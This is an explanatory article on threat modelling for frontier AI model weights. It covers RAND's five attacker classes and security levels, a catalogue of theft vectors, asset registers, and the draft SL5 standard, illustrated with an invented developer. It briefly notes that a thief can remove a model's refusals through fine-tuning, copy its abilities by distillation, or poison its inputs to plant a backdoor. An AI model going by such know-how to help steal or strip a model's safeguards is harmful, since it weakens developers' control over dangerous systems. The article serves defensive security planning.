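# Asset-based threat modelling for securing frontier AI model weights

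## Model weights, algorithmic secrets and two ways to plan their protection

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A language model turns text into numbers, then uses the weights to transform those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions into a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly using a very large amount of data until the output becomes useful. Nearly everything the model can do is encoded in them. They are stored as a set of files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time).

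### What a stolen copy gives

Weights cost far more to make than to use. In its study of how to protect them, RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. That money paid for computation, which for GPT-4 amounted to thousands of processor-years. The developer (the organisation that trains and holds the model) also needed training data and accumulated technical improvements. Someone who copies the finished files avoids the cost of training and doesn't need to obtain the data or develop the improvements.

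According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network the weights fit into. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments that add up to about 750 words). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The figures and models are old, but training a model costs so much more than running it that the argument hardly depends on the exact amounts. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, went through the same calculation in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He called the thief's remaining needs "fairly small potatoes" and added that the direct training cost leaves out talent and infrastructure.

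A thief also escapes the developer's control. Customers normally reach a frontier model through an interface on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for dangerous requests. The developer can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. The copy does keep its training to decline certain requests, because that training is stored in the weights. But as Nevo pointed out, whoever has the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. No one can recall a stolen copy, either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

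Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one obsolete. Nevo thought the answer depends on what the developer is worried about. In a race between countries for the best model, a stolen copy loses value over time, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the developer's having a better one a few months later makes no difference.

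A developer might also lose algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Someone with a copy of the weights has one finished model immediately, whereas an algorithmic secret helps them build other models, and only if they also have the computing power, data and staff to use it. Weights can take up terabytes, which are hard to move unnoticed, and most people who use a model never need to read its weights directly. RAND observed that an architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to take away in their head, and that many employees have to know it to do their jobs. The same is true of much other know-how.

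### How the subject narrowed to the weights

Early writing on AI security covered much more than model weights. In 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser published a post on information security careers as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks. Jeffrey Ladish, then on the security team at the AI developer Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, a governance researcher, later followed it with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which argued that states would come to see advanced AI as strategically important and would hack the organisations building it. Ladish and Heim stressed that this threat depends on how important states believe the technology is, whether or not they are right.

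Ladish and Heim were pessimistic mostly because AI projects are complex. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and each developer on a project like that has a laptop and some access to the models. The Linux kernel, one software component among many, has over 20 million lines of code. Ladish and Heim thought defending such a project against ordinary criminals was difficult but not extraordinarily so, and defending it against a state was extremely difficult. They pointed to the Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013, and to the Manhattan Project, which failed to keep its secrets despite the stakes. Their list of likely targets included chip and software suppliers and researchers who study AI governance.

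After an interim report in 2023 and interviews with 32 experts, RAND narrowed its 2024 study to the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of frontier weights. It set aside the confidentiality of architecture, training data and source code, along with the misuse of legitimate access. RAND reasoned that weights bring together everything that went into training, and that they are easier to guard than the other assets because they are so large and few people need to read them. These are good reasons to start with weights, but they do less to show how much of a developer's value guarding them would protect.

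### Starting from the assets

A threat model is a structured account of what is to be protected, from whom, and how it could be lost. The traditional way to build one starts with an inventory. In an asset-based threat model the analyst draws up an asset register, with one row for each thing to be protected, and then enters for each row who might want it, what its loss would cause and how likely the loss is. The usual way to combine the last two is

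risk = likelihood × consequence.

Take a bakery, with invented numbers:

| Asset | Chance of loss in a year | Cost of the loss | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the till overnight | 10% | £500 | £50 a year |
| Delivery van | 2% | £20,000 | £400 a year |
| Recipe card for the house loaf | 1% | £30,000 | £300 a year |

The till is the most likely thing to be stolen, but losing it matters least. Suppose a better lock for the van costs £150 a year and halves the chance of theft. It saves £200 a year on average, so the baker should buy it. A £150 safe for the till can save at most £50, so the baker should not. The great attraction of this method is that people can use it to decide where spending on protection is worthwhile and where it is not.

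Each figure in the likelihood column combines two guesses. The van's 2% might mean a 10% chance that somebody tries to steal it this year and a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the standard American reference, makes the same distinction. Analysts estimate how likely an attack is to start, then how likely it is to do harm once started, and combine the estimates. For a deliberate attacker, they consider intent, capability and targeting. They also specify a time period, because a likelihood of 2% means little without one.

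NIST calls risk "typically a function of" impact and likelihood but prescribes no rule for combining them. Multiplying them makes sense when both are real quantities, as in the bakery example. It makes much less sense when an analyst scores each from 1 to 5, because a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2, and the product looks more exact than the scores behind it. NIST warns that numbers lose much of their rigour when they hide subjective judgements. This matters for weights because RAND counted only one or two leaks of frontier models, whereas insurers have long records of stolen vans. NIST also lets an analyst keep different kinds of harm separate instead of adding them up, which suits a developer whose own losses may be small compared with the harm a stolen model does to others.

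The method has long been part of official guidance. NIST published the first edition of its guide, *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems*, in 2002 and replaced it with the current edition in September 2012. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) still has organisations record the likelihood and impact of threats to their assets in a risk register.

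An analyst can start from assets, from threats (who might attack and how), or from vulnerabilities (weaknesses already present in a system). According to NIST, all three approaches cover the same factors in a different order, but the starting point can bias the results and leave some risks unnoticed. NIST recommends checking the work from a second starting point.

The current edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), similarly contrasts an event-based approach with the asset-based one. According to the training company PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, an organisation using the event-based approach starts with broad scenarios about who might want to do what to it, and judges how severe each would be. With the asset-based approach, it examines assets, threats and vulnerabilities in detail to work out the likelihood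 of a particular scenario and the options for dealing with it.

The two methods may not differ much. A textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, notes that an asset register can be too detailed or too slow for some organisations, but reports that the British standard BS 7799-3 treats the two methods as fundamentally identical. That seems right for record-keeping, since "a foreign state runs our stolen model" and "weights: copied by a foreign state" are the same entry in different words. In practice, the methods differ in what the analyst thinks of first, as NIST pointed out.

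### Starting from the attacker

A security-level framework sets graded levels of protection. Each level is defined by the strongest class of attacker it should stop and has its own list of controls. The best-known example in AI is RAND's five levels for protecting model weights.

The idea is older than frontier AI. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, has security levels from SL 0 to SL 4. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* summarises SL 0 as having no requirements and SL 1 as protecting against casual or accidental violations. SL 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and little motivation. SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to industrial systems, and SL 4 goes beyond that. The lecture notes OT Security Notes (2026) give an employee who accidentally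 clicks a phishing link as an example for SL 1, and an opportunist with publicly available tools for SL 2.

RAND also abbreviates its levels to SL, but a factory's SL 3 does not correspond to an AI developer's SL3. The two scales are similar in design, though RAND's may not derive from the other. In describing its method, RAND names other frameworks, chiefly from NIST and the research organisation MITRE.

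An analyst using an asset-based model estimates what could be lost and how likely the loss is, while one using a security-level framework decides which attacker must be stopped. A baker using security levels might decide that the shop must withstand a burglar with a crowbar but not a trained locksmith, and choose locks to match, without guessing how many burglars will come this year. This makes planning easier for model weights, because the chance that a foreign intelligence service will try to steal a given model is about the hardest number to estimate. But the list of protections doesn't show why that attacker was the right one to plan for. Someone has to decide that beforehand, and it's hard to see how they could do so without some view of how much harm a loss would do and who is likely to try.

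The earlier industrial standard, from the IEC, explicitly combines both methods. Plant owners group their assets into zones according to risk, assess each zone and each channel between zones, and only then assign a target level, which determines the controls. Another part of the standard, *Industrial communication networks* (2013), defines the level that a control system is capable of reaching, which the owner can compare with the target for a specific asset.

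RAND also wanted security levels so that developers and policymakers would have shared terms for debating security. A developer's own threat model rests on private information that it can't responsibly publish, and RAND accepted that developers should keep building such threat models. But if a theft would hurt the public, one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far outside the company, and policymakers need some way to discuss it. That need has grown as more developers publish policies that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous AI capabilities. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

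### Value outside the file

Both methods work best on assets with clear boundaries, because the asset-based analyst wants to list each asset in a register and the designer of a security level wants to put controls around it. A weight file suits both. The bakery's recipe card, at £300 a year, looked equally simple, but it is a poor stand-in for what the baker fears losing. A competitor can buy a loaf and work backwards from it, a second copy of the recipe may be in the other branch's kitchen, and an assistant who leaves to open a shop across the road takes the method along without stealing anything.

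Each of these has a counterpart at an AI developer. A competitor can acquire some of a better model's abilities without access to its weights by training its own model on the better model's outputs (distillation). Copies of the weights, and other models derived from them, may be stored on less well-defended machines. People carry algorithmic secrets in their memory. These are all examples of diffuse value, meaning value that is not held in one item that can be listed, stored and guarded.

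Attacks that bypass the weights file are a fair test of both planning methods, because they matter more as the file becomes better protected. NIST calls this threat shifting, in which attackers respond to a defence by changing their timing, resources or methods, or by choosing a less protected target. A developer that makes its weights very hard to steal gives a determined competitor a reason to target the model's outputs and the developer's staff instead.

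In principle, both methods allow for diffuse value. NIST's definition of an asset covers anything an organisation values, including intangibles such as reputation, so a register can have a row for "what our researchers know". RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes distillation and poorly secured extra copies. Filling in the row is difficult because an analyst has to define what counts as losing something the developer still has afterwards, and estimate the likelihood of a leak that may happen gradually, through people, including customers, who have legitimate access.

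## How security-level frameworks turn an attacker into a list of controls

To build its five security levels, RAND sorted attacks into classes by size, listed the techniques that could help someone steal model weights, estimated how well each technique would work for each class, and then put together controls to match. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security officials, eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

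This example uses an invented developer, Calder, and illustrative numbers. Calder employs 600 people and sells access to one frontier model over the internet. The model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and 80 employees can read the files directly.

### Five classes of attack

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. Each is a combination of people, time, money, and whatever infrastructure and access the attackers start with. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study on algorithmic secrets, kept the definitions unchanged:

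| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals (an insider has far less) | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
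| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades |

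The classes describe operations, and one organisation can run operations in several classes. When a capable hacking group attacks companies at random, for example, that operation is OC2. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Calder therefore has to ask both whether a particular state might attack it and how much that state would commit to the attack.

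The budgets exclude what an attacker has already spent on tools. At OC4, $10 million spread over 100 people for a year comes to $100,000 each, which might just about pay their salaries, so the figure only makes sense if the state already has its tools. RAND gives the example of an analyst who prices a way of running code through the Chrome browser at $500,000. A state that already has such a tool can use it again for much less, so a developer can't conclude that it is safe just because the estimated cost of an attack exceeds the attacker's budget.

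OC3 covers two very different attackers. A crime syndicate has professional skills and up to $1 million to spend but no access to the developer. A disgruntled senior researcher may have neither money nor hacking skills but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because a developer has to invest about as much to defend robustly against either, even though the measures only partly overlap. The benchmark for this class therefore includes both sets of measures.

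This means Calder can't reach the third level by keeping criminals out and trusting its staff. Some of the spending on insider threats also protects against outsiders, because an outsider who takes over an employee's laptop gets the employee's access. But a single scale hides important differences. Calder would fall short of the third level if it had superb outer defences but no protection against insiders, and so would a company with neither.

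### Thirty-eight ways towards the weights

An attack vector is one distinct technique by which an attacker can advance towards an asset. A real operation usually chains several. RAND's catalogue has 38 of them, in nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
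| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding an additional, less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds information |
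| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting an employee |

RAND listed a technique if its researchers found a case where it had worked against a real digital system, or if several experts testified that such cases existed but weren't public. RAND also listed some newer techniques, several of them AI-specific, when most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to work.

The attacks in the catalogue range from military takeover to mundane methods. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a media-program flaw that the vendor had patched more than two years earlier. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives them full remote control of a device.

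RAND left out attacks that are unlikely to help anyone steal weights, such as poisoning the training data so that the model behaves badly. It also assumed that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, so a developer whose own government might send in its intelligence services has a much harder problem than the catalogue suggests.

The catalogue's range matters more than its length, because attacks from different categories can be different ways to steal the same file. If Calder puts armed guards around its main data centre but a researcher has left a forgotten copy of the weights on an ordinary server, a thief will target that server instead. RAND concludes that extra spending against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

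### From a feasible attack to a required control

RAND next estimated the feasibility of each vector, meaning the chance that it works when a given class of attacker tries it. With the experts' help, it scored every combination of vector and class from 1 (low) to 5 (high). According to the study's press release (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80% chance.

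The scores determine where controls first appear. If *s(v, k)* is the score of vector *v* for attackers of class *k*, then the controls against *v* go into level

*L(v)* = the smallest *k* for which *s(v, k)* > 1.

Suppose a technique scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5 (again, invented numbers). Measures against it start at the third security level, the first meant to stop someone with a realistic chance of using it. This rule is cautious because any score above the minimum calls for measures, even if the technique would probably fail.

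RAND found eight vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defences against these. The attacker-first method is probably most useful because it can reveal kinds of attack that the security team has never had reason to think about.

The rule gives the level at which a defence should start, but it can't determine which defence to use or how much of it is enough. To decide those, RAND went back to its experts over several rounds. It also allowed for interactions between controls and for the need for a second control when one fails. RAND describes this process as general engagement with expert feedback rather than a strict formula, so nobody can calculate the final lists from the scores.

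How much to trust the lists therefore depends on how far the experts agreed. They largely agreed on the first two levels. On the third, some wanted slightly more security, some slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. The lists for the fourth and fifth levels are the most expensive to follow and the least certain, because the experts disagreed about basic matters. Some thought the third level's controls would already stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

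### What a developer has to do at each level

Each security level (SL) matches the operational capacity (OC) of the same number. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs (OC1), at SL2 most professional opportunists (OC2), at SL3 crime syndicates or insiders (OC3), and at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4). The wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations (OC5).

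SL5's "could plausibly be claimed" is weaker than "can likely thwart", which is a prediction about the system. The SL5 wording requires only that a reasonable person could make that prediction, and another reasonable person might reject it. Given how much the experts disagreed, RAND could hardly have promised more. Summarising SL5 as "secure against nation states" omits the qualification that this is only a plausible claim.

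The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has all the controls from SL1 and SL2. SL1 consists largely of controls that come with modern platforms and sensible settings, such as multifactor authentication, regular updates and basic access controls.

To reach SL2, Calder has to apply ordinary security measures thoroughly and everywhere. It has to keep the weights on servers and off laptops, track each copy on its network, store its encryption keys in a dedicated management system, and log every sensitive interaction. It also needs guards to control entry to the data centres, outside specialists to review its security, and a bug-bounty programme to reward people who report flaws. All 80 employees with access to the weights could keep that access. The SL2 threat model doesn't include insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

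At SL3, Calder has to assume that attackers have access or abilities it didn't expect. It moves the weights to centrally managed storage on dedicated machines. Employees work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Calder starts an insider threat programme, sets up decoy systems to catch intruders, and limits how many queries anyone can make with the same credentials. It pays an elite outside team to attack it, and shows the team its designs and code. It checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It must also have two independent layers of security.

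The hardest part to settle would be how many of the 80 people with access should keep it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts that number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing the conflict by giving most people a restricted interface that lets them use the weights but not read them out.

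SL4 brings in four independent layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware. One of them is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The arithmetic is simple:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave.

Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy Calder's 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, the copy would take about 185 days, which would give Calder far longer to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents the move from SL3 to SL4 as a way to lengthen covert exfiltration (moving data out of the developer's systems without permission) from minutes and hours to days and years.

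Rate limits also restrict the answers that customers need. If Calder sends customers a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, the legitimate traffic alone could carry 2 terabytes in about six days. A limit of 1 megabit a second would shut the business down. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits, which some thought incredibly useful and nearly free of side effects, and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Whether a limit is practical probably depends largely on whether a developer can separate customer traffic from all other outbound traffic.

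SL5 would completely change how Calder works. The weights stay on a network isolated from the outside world, except when the model is serving customers. Nobody enters the facility unsupervised, and staff routinely inspect every device. Every calculation the model makes takes the same time, because differences in timing can leak information. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. Calder provides protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material. Engineers cannot plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault, which has to wait until they find another way. The benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security.

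In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible to achieve. It thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it, and that nobody knew how to meet the requirements while serving a model to online customers.

### How the levels became standards

RAND said in 2024 that security teams should use its benchmarks to inform their own decisions, and that the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An entry such as "insider threat program" gives a team something to consider, but an auditor couldn't use it to decide whether a developer had done enough.

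RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) expands SL3 into 262 controls, compared with the roughly 40 short entries that the 2024 benchmark added at this level. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

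*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for SL5, the top of the scale. It was published for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The task force's technical groups include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Many of the other controls will come from existing high-security standards.

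This draft also builds on SP 800-53. It is what NIST calls an overlay, which adds guidance and fills in some of the blanks that the NIST catalogue leaves for each organisation. For example, one NIST control requires two people to authorise certain actions, but leaves the organisation to define which actions. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to focus on operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal clearance levels.

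The draft protects more than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list four kinds of critical asset:

- "covered models", meaning frontier models that pass a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy demands stronger safeguards) and that the developer has designated as needing SL5;
- AI research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models;
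- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor in it;
- outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation or reverse engineering.

The standard is also meant to protect the integrity and availability of these assets, so it addresses sabotage as well as theft. On paper, it covers a good deal of diffuse value, but its controls may not protect that value well because most of the strictest ones guard the weights.

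Calder would have to put its model inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a larger network that is itself cut off from outside connections. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody can write and run code there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights in even if everything else fails. Anyone who needs to move more data than the limit allows has to carry it out on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. They suggest, speculatively, that sites might exchange training updates once a day on disks carried between them.

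Ordinary research happens outside the enclave, on the wider isolated network. In the draft, this setup is mainly intended for a developer close to automating AI research, whose models write and run their own experiments. The draft predicts that at that point a model's value will come increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from selling access to it, which makes isolation somewhat easier to accept. A developer like Calder, which depends on its online customers, would find isolation much harder to accept.

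RAND has also partly revised its verdict that SL5 is out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models, and concludes that developers can build them today with proven technologies. The design uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that key components behave as intended. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They don't give a developer a way to train a frontier model, or to serve millions of customers, at SL5.

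Thiergart and colleagues are more cautious about the chips, partly because they want to protect training as well. They point out that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, although it needs to work even if an attacker controls that processor. Commercial chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. New hardware takes years to develop, so an AI developer that wants better chips in 2029 needs to be talking to the manufacturers now.

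### What the levels leave out

A security level contains no estimate of what the asset is worth, how likely anyone is to attack it, or whether the controls are worth their cost. RAND acknowledges in its 2024 study that the levels alone don't imply which one a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the framework as a way to work out what an organisation would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a given asset against a given class of adversary.

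To decide whether to move up a level, Calder would need the quantities from an asset-based threat model. Let *a* be the chance that someone mounts a serious attack this year, *q₃* and *q₄* the chance that the attack succeeds at SL3 and SL4, *H* the harm from a theft, and *C* the yearly cost of the extra controls. Ignoring everything except theft, the move pays for itself if

*C* < *a* × (*q₃* − *q₄*) × *H*.

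Suppose Calder puts *a* at 20%, thinks SL4 would cut an attacker's chance of success from 60% to 20%, and expects to pay $400 million a year. The controls would lower the yearly chance of theft by 8 percentage points, so they are worth buying if a theft would do more than $5 billion of harm. The security levels help Calder estimate *q₃* and *q₄*, though only in words such as "likely", and don't help with *a* or *H*. Two developers who both aim for SL4 get the same list of controls, even if one developer's model could do a hundred times as much harm as the other's.

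The burden on developers did influence the design. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and RAND tells developers that effort rises steeply with each level. But the benchmarks don't include prices. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. He wants the US government to develop the tools and build small prototypes first, rather than have developers spend the full amount now, so that the country can raise security quickly if AI becomes critical to its national security. This is sensible when nobody can estimate *a* or *H* with any confidence, though it still assumes that they could become large.

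In practice, applying the controls requires the developer to make the missing estimates. SL3 requires it to keep a risk register. Under the SL5 draft, the developer designates which models need protection. Which parts of the US government's rules for secure buildings apply depends on whether the developer is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly allow a developer that thinks its weights are the likelier target to choose SL4 for them and only the second level of a parallel scale for its algorithmic secrets.

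### Compliance and security

A more basic objection to documents that define security levels is that they tend to equate security with enforcing policy. Somebody writes rules about who may do what, and the system counts as secure if nobody can break them. But enforcing a bad rule perfectly doesn't protect anything, and there is no reason to think anyone can write perfect rules for something as complicated as an AI developer.

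The SL5 draft gives this objection some support. Many of the underlying NIST controls begin with "enforce", followed by a blank for the organisation to fill in. If Calder omits a dangerous command from the list of those that need two people's approval, it can comply fully and still lose the weights through that command. The draft also requires developers to screen all incoming data for content designed to compromise their models, though it acknowledges that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated adversaries and requires investment in research as well. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its secure facilities.

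Compliance can also become weaker than the document intended. Complete isolation and strict control of suppliers are so expensive that a company may be tempted to adopt a cheaper substitute and call it equivalent. This might begin with RAND's own SL5 list, which asks for a completely isolated network but also for strict limits on external connections to it, even though such a network would have none.

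RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs. It also observed that general frameworks, including one of NIST's, have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, and that organisations can follow them faithfully and still be insecure. For something as dangerous to outsiders as a frontier model, RAND preferred to err towards fixed lists. The objection to fixed lists does not apply to some of the controls. For example, a physical limit on bandwidth works the same way whether or not anyone wrote the right rule about who may copy the weights.

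A defender of the levels can go further and treat the list of controls as secondary. On this reading, SL5 is a claim about results, for instance that a top-priority effort by a leading state to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing within two years. A developer that has implemented every control isn't at SL5 if that claim is false. This answers the objection in principle, since the claim isn't about policy. It also clarifies the disagreement, because a sceptic can accept the definition but deny that any set of measures would give a file in daily use that much protection.

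*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also calls for numbers of this kind. In the version of its safety policy assessed there, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The assessment scored the company 10% for setting quantitative containment thresholds, because it found only a vague estimate of the resources Anthropic would devote to the task and no figure for the protection they should achieve.

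A stated probability of stopping attacks needs to specify whether it applies to one operation or a whole year. If five independent OC4 operations targeted Calder in a year and each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all five would fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. RAND's definition of SL4 covers "most" standard operations, so an organisation could meet SL4 and still lose its weights to one of the others.

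Such a claim is also much harder to test than to state. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack strategically important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. Suppose every exercise were as strong as a real OC5 operation and independent of the others. To show with 95% confidence that such attacks fail at least 90% of the time, Calder would need to survive 29 in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At four a year, that would take more than seven years, by which time the model and the defences would have changed greatly. The exercises would also be weaker than assumed, because none would come close to the effort of 1,000 people working for years.

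So for the foreseeable future, the number for SL5 will be a judgement that test results can inform but not confirm. Calder can check parts of the claim more easily, by measuring how fast data can leave an enclave or hiring a team to try to get a dummy file out. One success by the team would be more informative than many failures, because it would reveal a route that a better-funded attacker could probably find too.

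## Listing the assets: weights, their copies and what they depend on

When Calder hires a team to smuggle out a dummy file, the team tests the defences around where the dummy is stored, but not those around a real copy of the weights on another server. An asset-based threat model therefore starts by working out what Calder holds and where it is.

The following facts about Calder, like the earlier ones, are invented. Its model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and cost $500 million to train. Storing each parameter in two bytes produces the 2-terabyte file. For its customers, Calder runs a compressed version that stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, and takes up 0.5 terabytes. The company's first asset register lists all of this in one row: "Model weights, 2 TB, encrypted, central storage."

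### How fine the rows should be

That single row for "the weights" is accurate but of little use to an analyst. If a cloud provider's staff can reach one copy and Calder's researchers can reach another, who could steal the weights depends on the copy. Calder could instead give every file on every server its own row, but staff would stop keeping the register up to date within a month.

Official guidance mostly lets the organisation choose how detailed the list should be. For example, the NIST control on supplier inventories, which Thiergart and colleagues include in their SL5 draft, calls for the level of detail the organisation needs to judge how critical each supplier is and to keep track of it. A workable rule for weights is that two copies can share a row if every later column would have the same entry for both. Copies on two hundred identical servers in one hall can share a single row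 with a count. A copy on a machine under a researcher's desk needs its own row, because different people can reach it.

G7 guidance (2026) sets out the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, a structured inventory of the components used to build a system and their supply-chain relationships. Calder could take part of its register from such a document, but it wouldn't show where the finished model went afterwards, which matters more for theft.

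### Eight types of asset

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, offer a more systematic way to begin. The three Intel researchers sort everything an attacker might target in an AI system into eight types:

| Type | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Users' questions, earlier conversation, results from tools |
| Outputs | Answers, error messages, actions the model requests |
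| Output details | Confidence scores, explanations, reasoning steps |
| Datasets | Data for training, testing and looking things up, with labels |
| Model parameters | Weights, the intermediate values of a calculation, updates during training |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules and thresholds for judging data or a model |
| Validation or monitoring results | Accuracy reports, patterns of failure |
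| Hyperparameters | The model's architecture, settings for training and data processing |

An analyst who has thought only about weights can use the list to check for other assets. An attacker could, for instance, use test results to find the model's weak points.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the dataset the most critical and sensitive asset of any AI system. RAND chose the weights instead, because developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so don't have exclusive control of it. The two probably disagree because they have different organisations in mind. A hospital that trains a small model on patient records has more to fear from losing the records than the weights, but the reverse is true of Calder, which trained mostly on text that others can also get.

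### Four degrees of reading

Security analysts traditionally treat confidentiality as something an attacker either breaks or doesn't. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues split it into four degrees. Applied to Calder's weights, they look like this:

- Inspect: the attacker reads the entire asset, for example by copying the whole 2-terabyte file.
- Partially inspect: the attacker reads some of it, perhaps because Calder cuts the connection halfway through.
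- Indirectly inspect: the attacker infers something about the weights from the model's answers or from how long it takes to calculate them.
- Monitor: the attacker sees when and how often Calder's servers use the weights, but learns nothing about what is in them.

The degrees are worth recording separately because the harm doesn't rise evenly with them. Half of a customer database is worth roughly half as much to a thief as the whole, but half of a weight file may be worth almost nothing. Attackers can also turn a weak degree into a stronger one. In the paper's example, someone works out a model's architecture by measuring its running time, so reading one thing indirectly gives them full knowledge of another.

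The same paper divides tampering into four degrees but does not subdivide availability (whether the owner can still use the asset), which brings the total to nine kinds of power. One is the power to add to an asset without being able to read it. An attacker who can slip pages into a public dataset has this power over any training data that includes the dataset.

### What the weights depend on

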